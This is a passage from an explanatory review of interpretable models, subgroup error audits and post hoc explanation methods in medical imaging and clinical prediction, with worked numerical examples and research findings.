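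The team then set the asthma term to zero. This was a cautious choice, since asthma arguably ought to raise the risk, but the team could not tell from the records by how much. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes another repair, adding a missing variable that is strongly correlated with asthma and retraining the model. Asthma by itself would then probably appear to raise the risk.

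Editing also lets people put their own mistakes or prejudices into a model. One of seven data scientists who tried the tool worried that anyone could add whatever relationship they wanted. The tool records every edit and lets users undo it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this won't stop someone from manipulating the predictions.

Opaque models trained on the same data can share these oddities. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, reports that a random forest and a set of boosted trees, two opaque models that each combine many decision trees, had also learned a strange age pattern, but that it was harder to detect in them.

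An additive model can also become too large to read in full. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody would study that many graphs, so they listed the largest contributions for one patient at a time. For one high-risk patient, the top six were all drugs that pointed to aggressive chemotherapy. Such a list explains a single prediction well, but someone who reads only the lists may miss an unsuspected rule that inspecting the whole model could reveal. Søgaard's argument that size alone can make a simple model opaque seems to apply here.

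### Two readable designs for images

A curve is useful only if its variable means something by itself, and a single X-ray pixel does not. Readable models for images therefore keep a deep network for the early steps and restrict the last ones. Grote calls this moderate interpretability by design and considers it more promising for medicine than relying on simple models alone, which he thinks may not be feasible.

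A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named findings and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings only:

findings = g(image)
diagnosis = f(findings)

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the design to 36,369 knee X-rays. Their network predicted ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then used these to grade the severity of osteoarthritis. If the model predicts a bone spur where a radiologist sees only an artefact, she can correct that value and get a new grade. Simulated corrections substantially improved accuracy.

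The second step, f, is not always readable. In the knee model it was a small three-layer neural network, though it had only ten inputs. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model that uses a decision tree for this step, so a doctor can follow the whole path from the findings to the diagnosis.

Prototype networks compare parts of an image with stored examples. During training, the network selects parts of the training images that are typical of each class. It then measures how closely the parts of a new image resemble them and adds up the results:

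score for a class = sum of (weight × similarity) over its stored examples

Suppose a network stores two examples of breast cancer, with weights of 2 and 1, and a new mammogram's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.2. The score for cancer is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.0. Rudin stresses that such comparisons are the model's actual calculation, unlike a post hoc explanation. Grote's main example is a mammography network of this general kind, which Barnett and colleagues modelled on how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

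If one of the stored examples were a scanner marker, a radiologist could notice it at once. She might miss a subtler fault, because deep layers still compute the similarity. The network may give two patches a high similarity score because of their brightness, when they look alike to her because of their shape.

### The accuracy cost for tabular records

Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than an opaque one, although many researchers assume it must be. She makes this claim mainly for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and blood pressure. She reasons that a limited dataset usually allows many different models to perform almost equally well. If this set of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large, it probably includes a readable one.

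She adds that tests on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of interpretability. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data, but it improved significantly once the researchers could interpret the results and correct the data.

Results on medical records mostly support her view. The emergency figures below come from *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026), and the others come from Caruana and colleagues. All the figures are AUCs, and boosting is the opaque method.

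| Prediction | Additive model with pairs | Boosting | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8576 | 0.8493 | 0.8432 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7833 | 0.7835 | 0.7523 |
| Admission from the emergency department | 0.8168 | 0.8208 | 0.7420 |

The emergency study is the most informative of these because Şakiroğlu and Çolak used 387,407 visits and held out the most recent patients for testing. The additive model's deficit of 0.004 was statistically significant but small, whereas logistic regression did much worse. A readable model thus lost little performance here, as long as it could fit curved relationships.

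None of the opaque models in the table is a deep network. That probably makes the comparison harder for the readable model, since *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. Lengerich and colleagues compared additive models directly with neural networks on the pneumonia records and found them about equally accurate.

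A readable model sometimes outperforms an opaque one. In *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a study of Aboriginal perinatal mental health, an additive model reached an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.795 for the best opaque model. Developers may still choose an opaque model. *Real-world risk stratification for coronary heart disease* reports that a linear model performed comparably to boosted trees, but the researchers chose the trees, partly because a post hoc method could explain the trees' individual predictions.

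*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) argues that an opaque model with added explanations can be the better choice. It reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. Its additive model used splines, which are smooth curves. Caruana and colleagues found that splines missed details in the pneumonia data and were less accurate than curves built from trees, so the type of curve may account for part of the gap. An additive model limited to pairs of variables can't represent an effect that depends on three together, so the gap in accuracy could be larger where such effects matter.

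Rudin accepts that readable models can take more work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train. Rudin argues that for a high-stakes decision, spending the extra time is better than using a flawed model. Since the accuracy differences are so small, her argument seems right for most tabular medical data.

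### The accuracy cost for images

Rudin's claim is less certain for images. She reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from, although they are harder to train. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck models had an average error of 0.418 on the severity scale, slightly better than the standard network's 0.441. On photographs of birds, however, their best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Radiologists use the ten knee findings directly to decide the grade, so the knee task was unusually well suited to bottleneck models.

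*DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) provides a broader medical test. Its model passes images through a large, unchanged pretrained network. It then adds up the evidence from 144 learned visual concepts and groups them into a smaller number of contrasts between diagnoses. The contributions of these contrasts sum exactly to the model's score. The model matched the best published results on skin lesions and blood cells and exceeded them on bone marrow cells, but fell 1.0 to 3.1 points short on chest X-rays.

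The readable design doesn't account for all of that gap, because the leading chest models had trained on X-rays beforehand or used sharper images. A hospital choosing a chest X-ray model today would still have to accept lower performance or choose a model without the readable design.

Claims that a readable model performs as well as a deep network also need checking. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) call their readable chest X-ray classifier competitive in *CXR-LanIC*, but the 0.88 accuracy they report is that of the opaque network they built it from.

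### Information that leaks through the findings

A concept bottleneck should pass on only the named findings, but its probabilities can also contain other information. Suppose a network gives bone spurs a probability of 0.92 on films from a hospital with many severe cases and 0.88 on films from elsewhere. A doctor would read both values as "bone spur present", but the second step could use the difference to identify films from the first hospital. Huang and colleagues list this leakage among the design's known weaknesses.

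The risk depends on how developers train the two steps. In joint training, they minimise a combined loss:

loss = error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings

With a small λ, the network can distort the findings if that improves the diagnosis. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which also used knee X-rays, warns that its results depend heavily on λ. A safer method is to train the second step on the radiologists' own findings. Because that step isn't trained on the network's probabilities, it can't learn a code hidden in them. Koh and colleagues' version had an error of 0.435 on the knee X-rays, against 0.418 for joint training, but its results varied too much between runs to show a real loss of accuracy.

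Even without leakage, a deep network still predicts the findings. It could predict a collapsed lung because it detected a chest drain, and the bottleneck would label the finding "collapsed lung". Koh and colleagues caution that a skewed test set can make findings based on such false correlations look accurate.

### The work of labelling

Someone also has to label the findings used to train a readable model. Labeling ten findings in each of 36,369 knee X-rays produces more than 360,000 labels, and few medical datasets have labels like these. But the extra labels let the knee models match a standard network's accuracy with far fewer training images.

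Huang and colleagues avoid this work by letting their model learn its concepts without labels. Each contrast sets one group of these concepts against another, and a second AI model, trained on medical images and text, generates a candidate name for each group. The researchers keep a name only if the association holds on separate images. This method takes much less work, but a doctor who reads such a name is relying on another network's interpretation, because nobody defined the groups in advance the way radiologists had defined a bone spur.

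### Bias that a doctor can read and still miss

The abundance of good models supports Rudin's case, but Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that equally accurate additive models can contradict one another. A doctor who examines one curve may therefore be looking at an accident of the training method. They also found that models using very few variables, though easier to read, can miss patterns in the data and be unfair to rare groups of patients.

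Bad labels remain a problem whichever model is chosen. Şakiroğlu and Çolak's emergency model predicts whom doctors admitted in the past, which may differ from who needed admission. If doctors had too often sent one group of patients home, the model could reproduce those decisions even though its curves are readable. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable method for tables, warns that its rules may reflect bias or measurement errors in the data.

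Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they knew it was medically wrong, but many biased patterns look reasonable. The risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was trained to predict the cost of care. An additive model also trained to predict cost would probably show it rising with the number of illnesses, and doctors would not object to that curve. The score did not use race as an input, so doctors would have no curve for race to inspect either.

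## Measuring errors group by group

An auditor can compare an opaque network's predictions with how ill patients really were, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for the cost-based risk score. The auditor needs the network's scores, a trustworthy diagnosis for each patient and a record of each patient's group.

### From a score to an error rate

A network gives each image a score, and staff act only on scores that cross a decision threshold. Every error rate depends on this threshold, so the auditor has to set it before measuring errors, using images outside the test set. No standard rule exists for choosing it. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) used the threshold that caught 80% of the positive images in a separate validation set. Another common choice is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed cases against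 false alarms.

The auditor then computes the false negative and false positive rates separately for each group. One rate alone can mislead, since a model that flags hardly anyone in a group will raise few false alarms there but miss many cases. Computing the same rates for combinations of groups, such as Black women, can reveal larger gaps than those for women or Black patients as a whole.

If the model outputs a risk for each patient, the auditor also checks its calibration in every group. About 20 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to be ill. If 35 in every 100 are ill in one group, the estimate is too low for that group.

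### How little a small group can show

Suppose a test set has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, 10% of the patients are ill, and the model flags 10% of the healthy ones.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ill patients flagged | 81 | 6 | 87 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 87% |
| 95% interval for sensitivity | 82% to 95% | 31% to 83% | 79% to 92% |
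| Healthy patients flagged | 81 of 810 | 9 of 90 | 90 of 900 |

The false negative rate is 10% in group A and 40% in group B. The overall sensitivity of 87% hides this difference because nine out of ten ill patients belong to group A.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. For a share p observed in n patients, the formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval

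For group B, with p = 0.6 and n = 10, the interval for sensitivity runs from about 31% to 83%. The model may serve group B almost as well as group A, or it may miss more than two-thirds of B's ill patients. Combining the intervals for A and B puts the gap between about 5 and 59 percentage points. A gap therefore probably exists, but the test set is too small to show how large it is. If the model had found just one more ill patient in B, the interval for the gap would have included zero. Estimating B's sensitivity to within ten points either way would take about 90 ill patients, which means testing about 900 people from group B.

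The false positive rate in B is less uncertain, at 5% to 18%, because 90 of the 100 patients are healthy. Dividing patients by more than one characteristic makes the shortage worse. If half of B's ill patients are women, the sensitivity for women in B depends on five people.

Real test sets can contain very few positive cases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audited the detection of rare findings on 1,500 Vietnamese chest X-rays. The five rare findings had 56 positive cases in total, and one had only three, before any division by sex or age.

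Several images of the same patient can also make a test set look larger than it is. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race labels among patients at random, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. When they treated every image as independent, 52% of their tests showed a significant difference in false positive rates. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%, the rate expected of a sound test.

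### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known audit of this kind in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained 121-layer networks on three public American collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and the NIH's collection (112,120). They also trained on all three combined. Average AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, at or near the best published performance.

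The audit used the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of patients with a disease whom the network labelled "no finding". The researchers applied the same threshold to everybody, choosing the one with the highest F1 score. For each collection, they averaged the results of five networks trained from different random starts.

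On MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and people insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for those on low incomes. Some combinations of these groups had even higher rates, and Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than White women. The groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer false alarms, so the networks were too quick to call these patients healthy, rather than less accurate for them in every way. In a triage system, that error would send a sick person to the back of the queue.

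The pattern was similar for age and sex on CheXpert and the combined data. On the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the oldest group was very small, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

### The dispute over the cause

In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the study could not show whether the networks had learned to underdiagnose, because the groups also differed in age and in how much disease they had. They did not claim that the networks were fair. In CheXpert, 7% of White women and 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 15% and 21% of those under 40. With groups this different, a single threshold will produce unequal error rates even if the signs of disease mean the same thing in every group. Developers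 can correct that by adjusting thresholds or reweighting the data.

Wrong labels are harder to handle. Suppose doctors recorded 20 of a group's 100 sick patients as healthy, and both the training and the test labels come from those records. The audit finds no gap if the network copies the doctors' mistakes, because it then agrees with every label, while a network that correctly identifies all 100 appears to raise 20 false alarms. Bernhardt and colleagues thought relabelling the data was the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one. They also pointed out that software had extracted the labels from written radiology reports. CheXpert's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' own annotations, where 1 is perfect.

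Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) raised a second objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, and *Nature Medicine* published a reply to both objections that year. The original study had warned that its labels might carry doctors' biases, and had argued that unequal underdiagnosis harms patients even when a difference in disease rates causes it. The argument about harm seems right, but a developer can't tell from it what to repair.

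Later checks have found little sign that labelling errors explain the gaps by sex or race. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist reread reports that the software had labelled "no finding" and found the labels about equally accurate across sexes and ethnicities. The labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40, so labelling errors don't readily explain why the 2021 networks underdiagnosed the young. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists' disagreements over CheXpert images were also fairly even between groups, except by age. However, the radiologist who reread the reports did not see the X-rays, so could not have noticed a disease the original doctor had missed.

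*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that deliberately created such errors. The researchers relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy in the training data, then tested the networks on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly where the two groups' images were hard to tell apart, because the networks could learn the right pattern from the other group. The more easily a network could tell the groups apart, the more its accuracy fell for the mislabelled group.

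### Equal ranking with unequal errors

Lotfinia and colleagues studied the effect of the shared threshold on a much larger scale. They combined nine public image networks with 13 chest findings to make 117 models, and compared race groups within each of two hospitals. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so moving the threshold cannot change it.

| Result for race groups | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
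|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed findings. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models typically flagged a given finding in 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that didn't have it, compared with 28% for White patients. They caught 50% of the X-rays that did have the finding for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. This happens when a model gives one group lower scores overall, because the same threshold is then stricter for that group, even if the model ranks patients equally well within each group.

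These results support Bernhardt and colleagues on the effect of a single threshold, but they don't explain why the scores differ. Age and the direction of the X-ray beam account for only part of the gap. When the researchers compared patients with the same hospital, age band and X-ray view, 88 of the 117 models still had significant differences in false positive rates. The gap also persisted when they pretrained networks on equal numbers of images from each race category, or even processed the images with a network whose parameters were random and untrained.

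The lack of significant gaps in AUC is weaker evidence of equal performance than it appears. In MIMIC-CXR the median difference was 0.060, and the tests could typically detect only differences above about 0.082, so they could have missed a moderate gap in ranking. Pooling patients from different hospitals causes the opposite error. It made the race gap in AUC significant in 40 models, probably because the race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions.

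For age, however, 64 of the 117 models had significant gaps in AUC within hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports substantially worse results for patients under 40 and over 65, who were less common in the data. If a model ranks these patients badly, changing its threshold won't fix the ranking.

Separate thresholds for each group also have practical problems. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that thresholds for small groups are unreliable, that covering combinations of groups quickly multiplies the number of thresholds needed, and that self-reported race can be inconsistent.

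Lowering the threshold for everyone gives doctors more work. Pham and colleagues reset the thresholds for rare findings to protect the worst-served group, while requiring at least 5% of alerts to be correct. On the Vietnamese images, the share of missed cases fell from 47% to 27% without any change in the model's scores, but alerts rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 studies. On MIMIC-CXR, the model still missed 74% of rare findings overall and 88% in the worst-served race group.

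### Skin tone and tissue slides

In dermatology, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) tested models on the Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Lee and colleagues report that the models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Because the diagnoses were confirmed, bad labels are less likely to explain this result than the chest X-ray gaps.

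Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight newer models on that set and a larger one and found no significant difference by skin type in any of them. This does not overturn the earlier result, because only 689 of their test images showed the two darkest of the six skin types, and the tests could typically detect only AUC gaps above about 0.074. Their models had also been trained on other images from the same two collections, which may have improved their results on dark skin.

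Differences also appear in the simpler task of outlining a lesion. The review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Benčević and colleagues that measured the overlap between a network's outline and the reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.904 on light skin, 0.878 on medium skin and 0.744 on dark skin. A poor outline need not lead to a wrong diagnosis, but it could distort later measurements of the lesion. Only three of the 24 imaging studies in the review examined fairness.

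Pathology models, which diagnose disease from images of tissue, also misdiagnose some demographic groups more often than others. Lee and colleagues list several factors that may contribute, including the hospital, the scanner, the stain, the tumour subtype and the labels. If patients from one group are mostly treated at one hospital, a gap that looks demographic may come from how that hospital's laboratory stains tissue.

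### Models that learn from reports

Some newer networks, called vision-language models, learn from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports and need no disease labels. To diagnose pneumonia, such a model compares an X-ray with two sentences, one stating that the patient has pneumonia and one stating the opposite, and picks the better match. Learning without labels could in theory avoid some human labelling bias.

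Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested the model CheXzero on images from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 CheXpert images, its AUCs for three findings were between 0.917 and 0.938, and it performed as well as three radiologists or better. But it missed findings at rates that differed more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rates did. Radiologists had labeled these images, so errors by report-reading software can't explain the difference.

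The study's p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, make the size of the gaps look more certain than it is. Values that small appear to come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the data as separate observations, so taking more resamples would lower the p-values even if no patients were added.

The Spanish images allowed a broader test, covering 48 findings that CheXzero could detect reasonably well. The gap in missed cases between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of them and reached 24 points for multiple nodules. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45 findings. It was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, because the model missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. But only 163 images across all ages showed such a tube.

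Training without labels did not reliably narrow the gaps. Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with a conventional network of similar overall accuracy. CheXzero had smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, the collection it was trained on, but generally larger ones on other collections.

### Why the measures conflict

When disease rates differ between groups, no realistic model can have both equal error rates across groups and good calibration in each, though an auditor might want both. Suppose a model assigns each patient a risk of either 50% or 10%, and both figures are exactly right in two groups of 1,000 patients. Staff flag everyone assigned 50%.

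| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk of 50% | 400 patients, 200 ill | 100 patients, 50 ill |
| Stated risk of 10% | 600 patients, 60 ill | 900 patients, 90 ill |
| Disease rate | 26% | 14% |
| Sensitivity | 200 of 260 (77%) | 50 of 140 (36%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 740 (27%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, yet it misses 23% of the ill patients in A and 64% of those in B. If a developer changed the model so that both error rates in B matched those in A, it would flag about 108 ill and 232 healthy patients in B. A flagged patient in B would then have a 32% chance of being ill, compared with 50% in A, so a stated risk of 50% would be wrong for group B.

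Bayes' rule shows that this doesn't depend on the numbers in the example:

odds of illness after a flag = odds of illness before it × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

If the groups have equal error rates, the fraction on the right is the same for both. If their disease rates differ, the odds that a flagged patient has the disease must then differ too, unless the model makes no errors.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this conflict in their results. Their networks were more likely to call a sick young patient healthy than a sick old one. But among patients the networks called healthy, the young were less likely to be ill than the old, because far fewer young patients were ill to begin with. A comparison based on that second measure would have favoured the young.

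The choice between the measures should depend on how a hospital will use the model. If the hospital uses it to decide who sees a doctor first, missed illness matters most, and equal sensitivity across groups is a reasonable aim. If doctors read the output as a probability and weigh it with other evidence, a risk estimate that is wrong for one group could mislead them about every patient in that group.

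### A gap without a cause

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data accurately represent a population whose health reflects social disparities. If patients were selected into the dataset in a biased way, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about that bias. A non-significant difference in a small group does not show that the model is safe for that group, and Lee and colleagues recommend recording such a result as uncertain.

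The 30-point gap between groups A and B in the 1,000-patient example may have arisen because the network saw too few patients from B during training, or because B's scores are lower overall and the shared threshold is too high for them. Doctors may also have mislabelled B's illnesses, or B's patients may attend a clinic with an older scanner. The error table would look the same in every case. A lower threshold might be enough if B's scores are shifted, but it would not correct wrong labels or train the network to interpret the older scanner's images.

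## Explaining single predictions with heat maps and feature scores

Measuring errors by group can show that a network misses more disease in some patients, but choosing a fix requires knowing what the network responded to in their images. To find out, auditors often use post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for one prediction at a time. The explanation is usually a heat map if the input is an X-ray, and it is a score for each feature if the input is a table of variables. These methods are popular because they work on networks that are already trained, but tests since 2018 have found serious faults in several of them.

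### Gradient maps

Training adjusts each parameter according to the slope of the loss. A gradient map uses the slope of the network's score for each input instead:

importance of input i = ∂(score) / ∂(xᵢ)

For an image, the method computes this slope for every pixel and displays the steepest ones as the brightest.

The two-input scanner network has the score 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). One healthy patient's film has the scanner marker (x2 = 1) but no white patch (x1 = 0). Only the first unit is active, so the score near this point is 2(x1 + x2) and the slope is 2 for both inputs. Judged by slope, the absent patch looks as important as the marker. The slopes are correct, since adding a faint patch would raise the score as fast as strengthening the marker. But the auditor wants to know why the network flagged this patient, and only the marker can be the reason, because the film has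 no patch.

Multiplying each slope by the value of its input solves the problem here, giving 0 for the patch and 2 for the marker. It doesn't help when a score has levelled off. If a network is already certain of its diagnosis, a slightly stronger marker changes nothing and the slope is zero, even though the marker produced the certainty. A method called Integrated Gradients therefore averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline b, often a black image, to the actual input x:

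importance of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope for input i along the path

### Grad-CAM

Maps of single pixels tend to look like scattered dots. Grad-CAM produces smoother maps by working on the network's last convolutional layer. Such a layer applies many small filters across the image, and each filter k produces a feature map Aₖ, a coarse grid of numbers recording where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

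weight of map k = average over the grid of ∂(score) / ∂(Aₖ)
heat map = ReLU(sum over k of weight × Aₖ)

Suppose one feature map has a value of 2 at the top right, where the patch is, and another has a value of 1 at the bottom left, where the marker is. If their weights are 1 and 3, the heat map shows 2 at the top right and 3 at the bottom left, so the marker contributes more. The ReLU removes places that count against the diagnosis.

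Smoother heat maps show less detail. ResNet-50 reduces a film of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7 cells, each standing for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software enlarges this grid to cover the film, which can make a rough location look precise.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the features are the players and the score is the payoff. Let v(S) be the score when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all the others take baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

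φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

This is the average amount that feature i adds to the score over all the orders in which the features could be added. For a patient with both the patch and the marker, and a baseline of zero for each, there are only two orders:

| Order | Added by the patch | Added by the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Patch first, then marker | 3 | 1 |
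| Marker first, then patch | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two values sum to the score of 4. For the healthy patient with only the marker, they are 0 and 2, which correctly attributes the score to the marker.

The result depends on the baseline. If the auditor chooses a typical bedside film, with the marker but no patch, the patient with both features gets 2 for the patch and 0 for the marker. Every film in the comparison has the marker, so the explanation no longer shows the shortcut, even though the network has not changed.

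The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so the widely used SHAP method approximates Shapley values. An exact calculation for the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built from 46 variables would require about 70 trillion sets.

### COVID-19 networks that relied on text and corners

The best-known success for heat maps in medicine came during the COVID-19 pandemic. Several papers had reported networks that could recognise the disease on chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington suspected that these networks had learned to recognise something other than the disease, because in many datasets all the COVID-19 X-rays came from one source and all the others from another. Their computer science department, the Allen School (2021), describes how they checked.

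Researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, using the published method, and tested them on X-rays from the same source and from other hospitals. Accuracy fell by half on the X-rays from other hospitals. To find out why, the researchers used heat maps and image-generating networks. The heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the X-ray, or the diaphragm, as well as or instead of the lungs. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, the team audited hundreds of networks, to allow for chance differences in training, and classified thousands of X-rays.

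Tests on the outside films had already shown that something was wrong, and the maps then suggested what it was. This helps because a developer who knows about the letters can remove them. The researchers also found that a network could appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many images, so a doctor who sees one map for one patient could miss them.

### Maps that barely change when the network is scrambled

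A heat map can look convincing without depending much on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and recomputing the maps at each stage. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network's predictions should change substantially.

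Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient map discards negative slopes on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

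Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Scrambling the top layers made the positive and negative scores unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the heat map after several more layers were scrambled. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. If a method gave the same map for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses as for one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

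The failures depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the parameter test on images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, so the original test may have been too strict for it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still warns that methods of this kind can score very well on other quality measures but give little help in understanding a model.

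Developers of newer methods now run the randomisation test themselves. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network designed to be interpretable patch by patch and reports that its maps changed greatly when the network's parameters were randomised. Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the parameters and still mark the wrong part of the image.

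### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Another test compares heat maps with outlines that radiologists draw around the disease. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues ran this test on seven heat-map methods using chest X-rays. Grad-CAM generally located disease best, but all seven did significantly worse than a human benchmark. The gap between Grad-CAM and the benchmark was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

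*MedicalPatchNet* used outlines from the same collection, CheXlocalize, to measure a hit rate, the share of cases where the brightest point of the map falls inside the radiologist's outline. The paper's own network, designed so that its predictions can be explained patch by patch, ranked patients almost as well as a standard network, with an average AUC of 0.907 over the ten outlined findings compared with 0.908.

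A poor match with the outline can mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the network relied on something outside the outline. If a network detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain, for example, an accurate map would highlight the drain and miss the outline, while an inaccurate map might highlight the lung and match it. These comparisons are therefore a good test of whether a map can show a doctor where the disease is, but a weak test of whether it shows what the network used.

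### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

To test whether the maps can detect bias, researchers need networks whose shortcuts they already know. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on altered X-rays of hands and knees and altered photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, which were used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other hand X-rays changed more than 85% of the predictions to "pre-puberty", and as normal if it changed fewer than 10%.

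They then measured how similar the maps were on a scale where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The results for hand X-rays with the tag shortcut were:

| Comparison | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged films, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.81 |
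| Normal network on tagged films, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and normal network on films without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it (first row), but they highlighted it almost as much when the network ignored it (second row). An auditor who saw a bright tag therefore could not tell whether the network had relied on it.

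The third row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary films. With guided backpropagation, the two networks' maps looked much alike, so they would give the auditor no reason to suspect a problem. The plain gradient maps differed more, but that would be little help in practice, because an auditor usually has one network and no normal version to compare it with. Even with both, a difference on untagged films wouldn't show that a tag was the cause.

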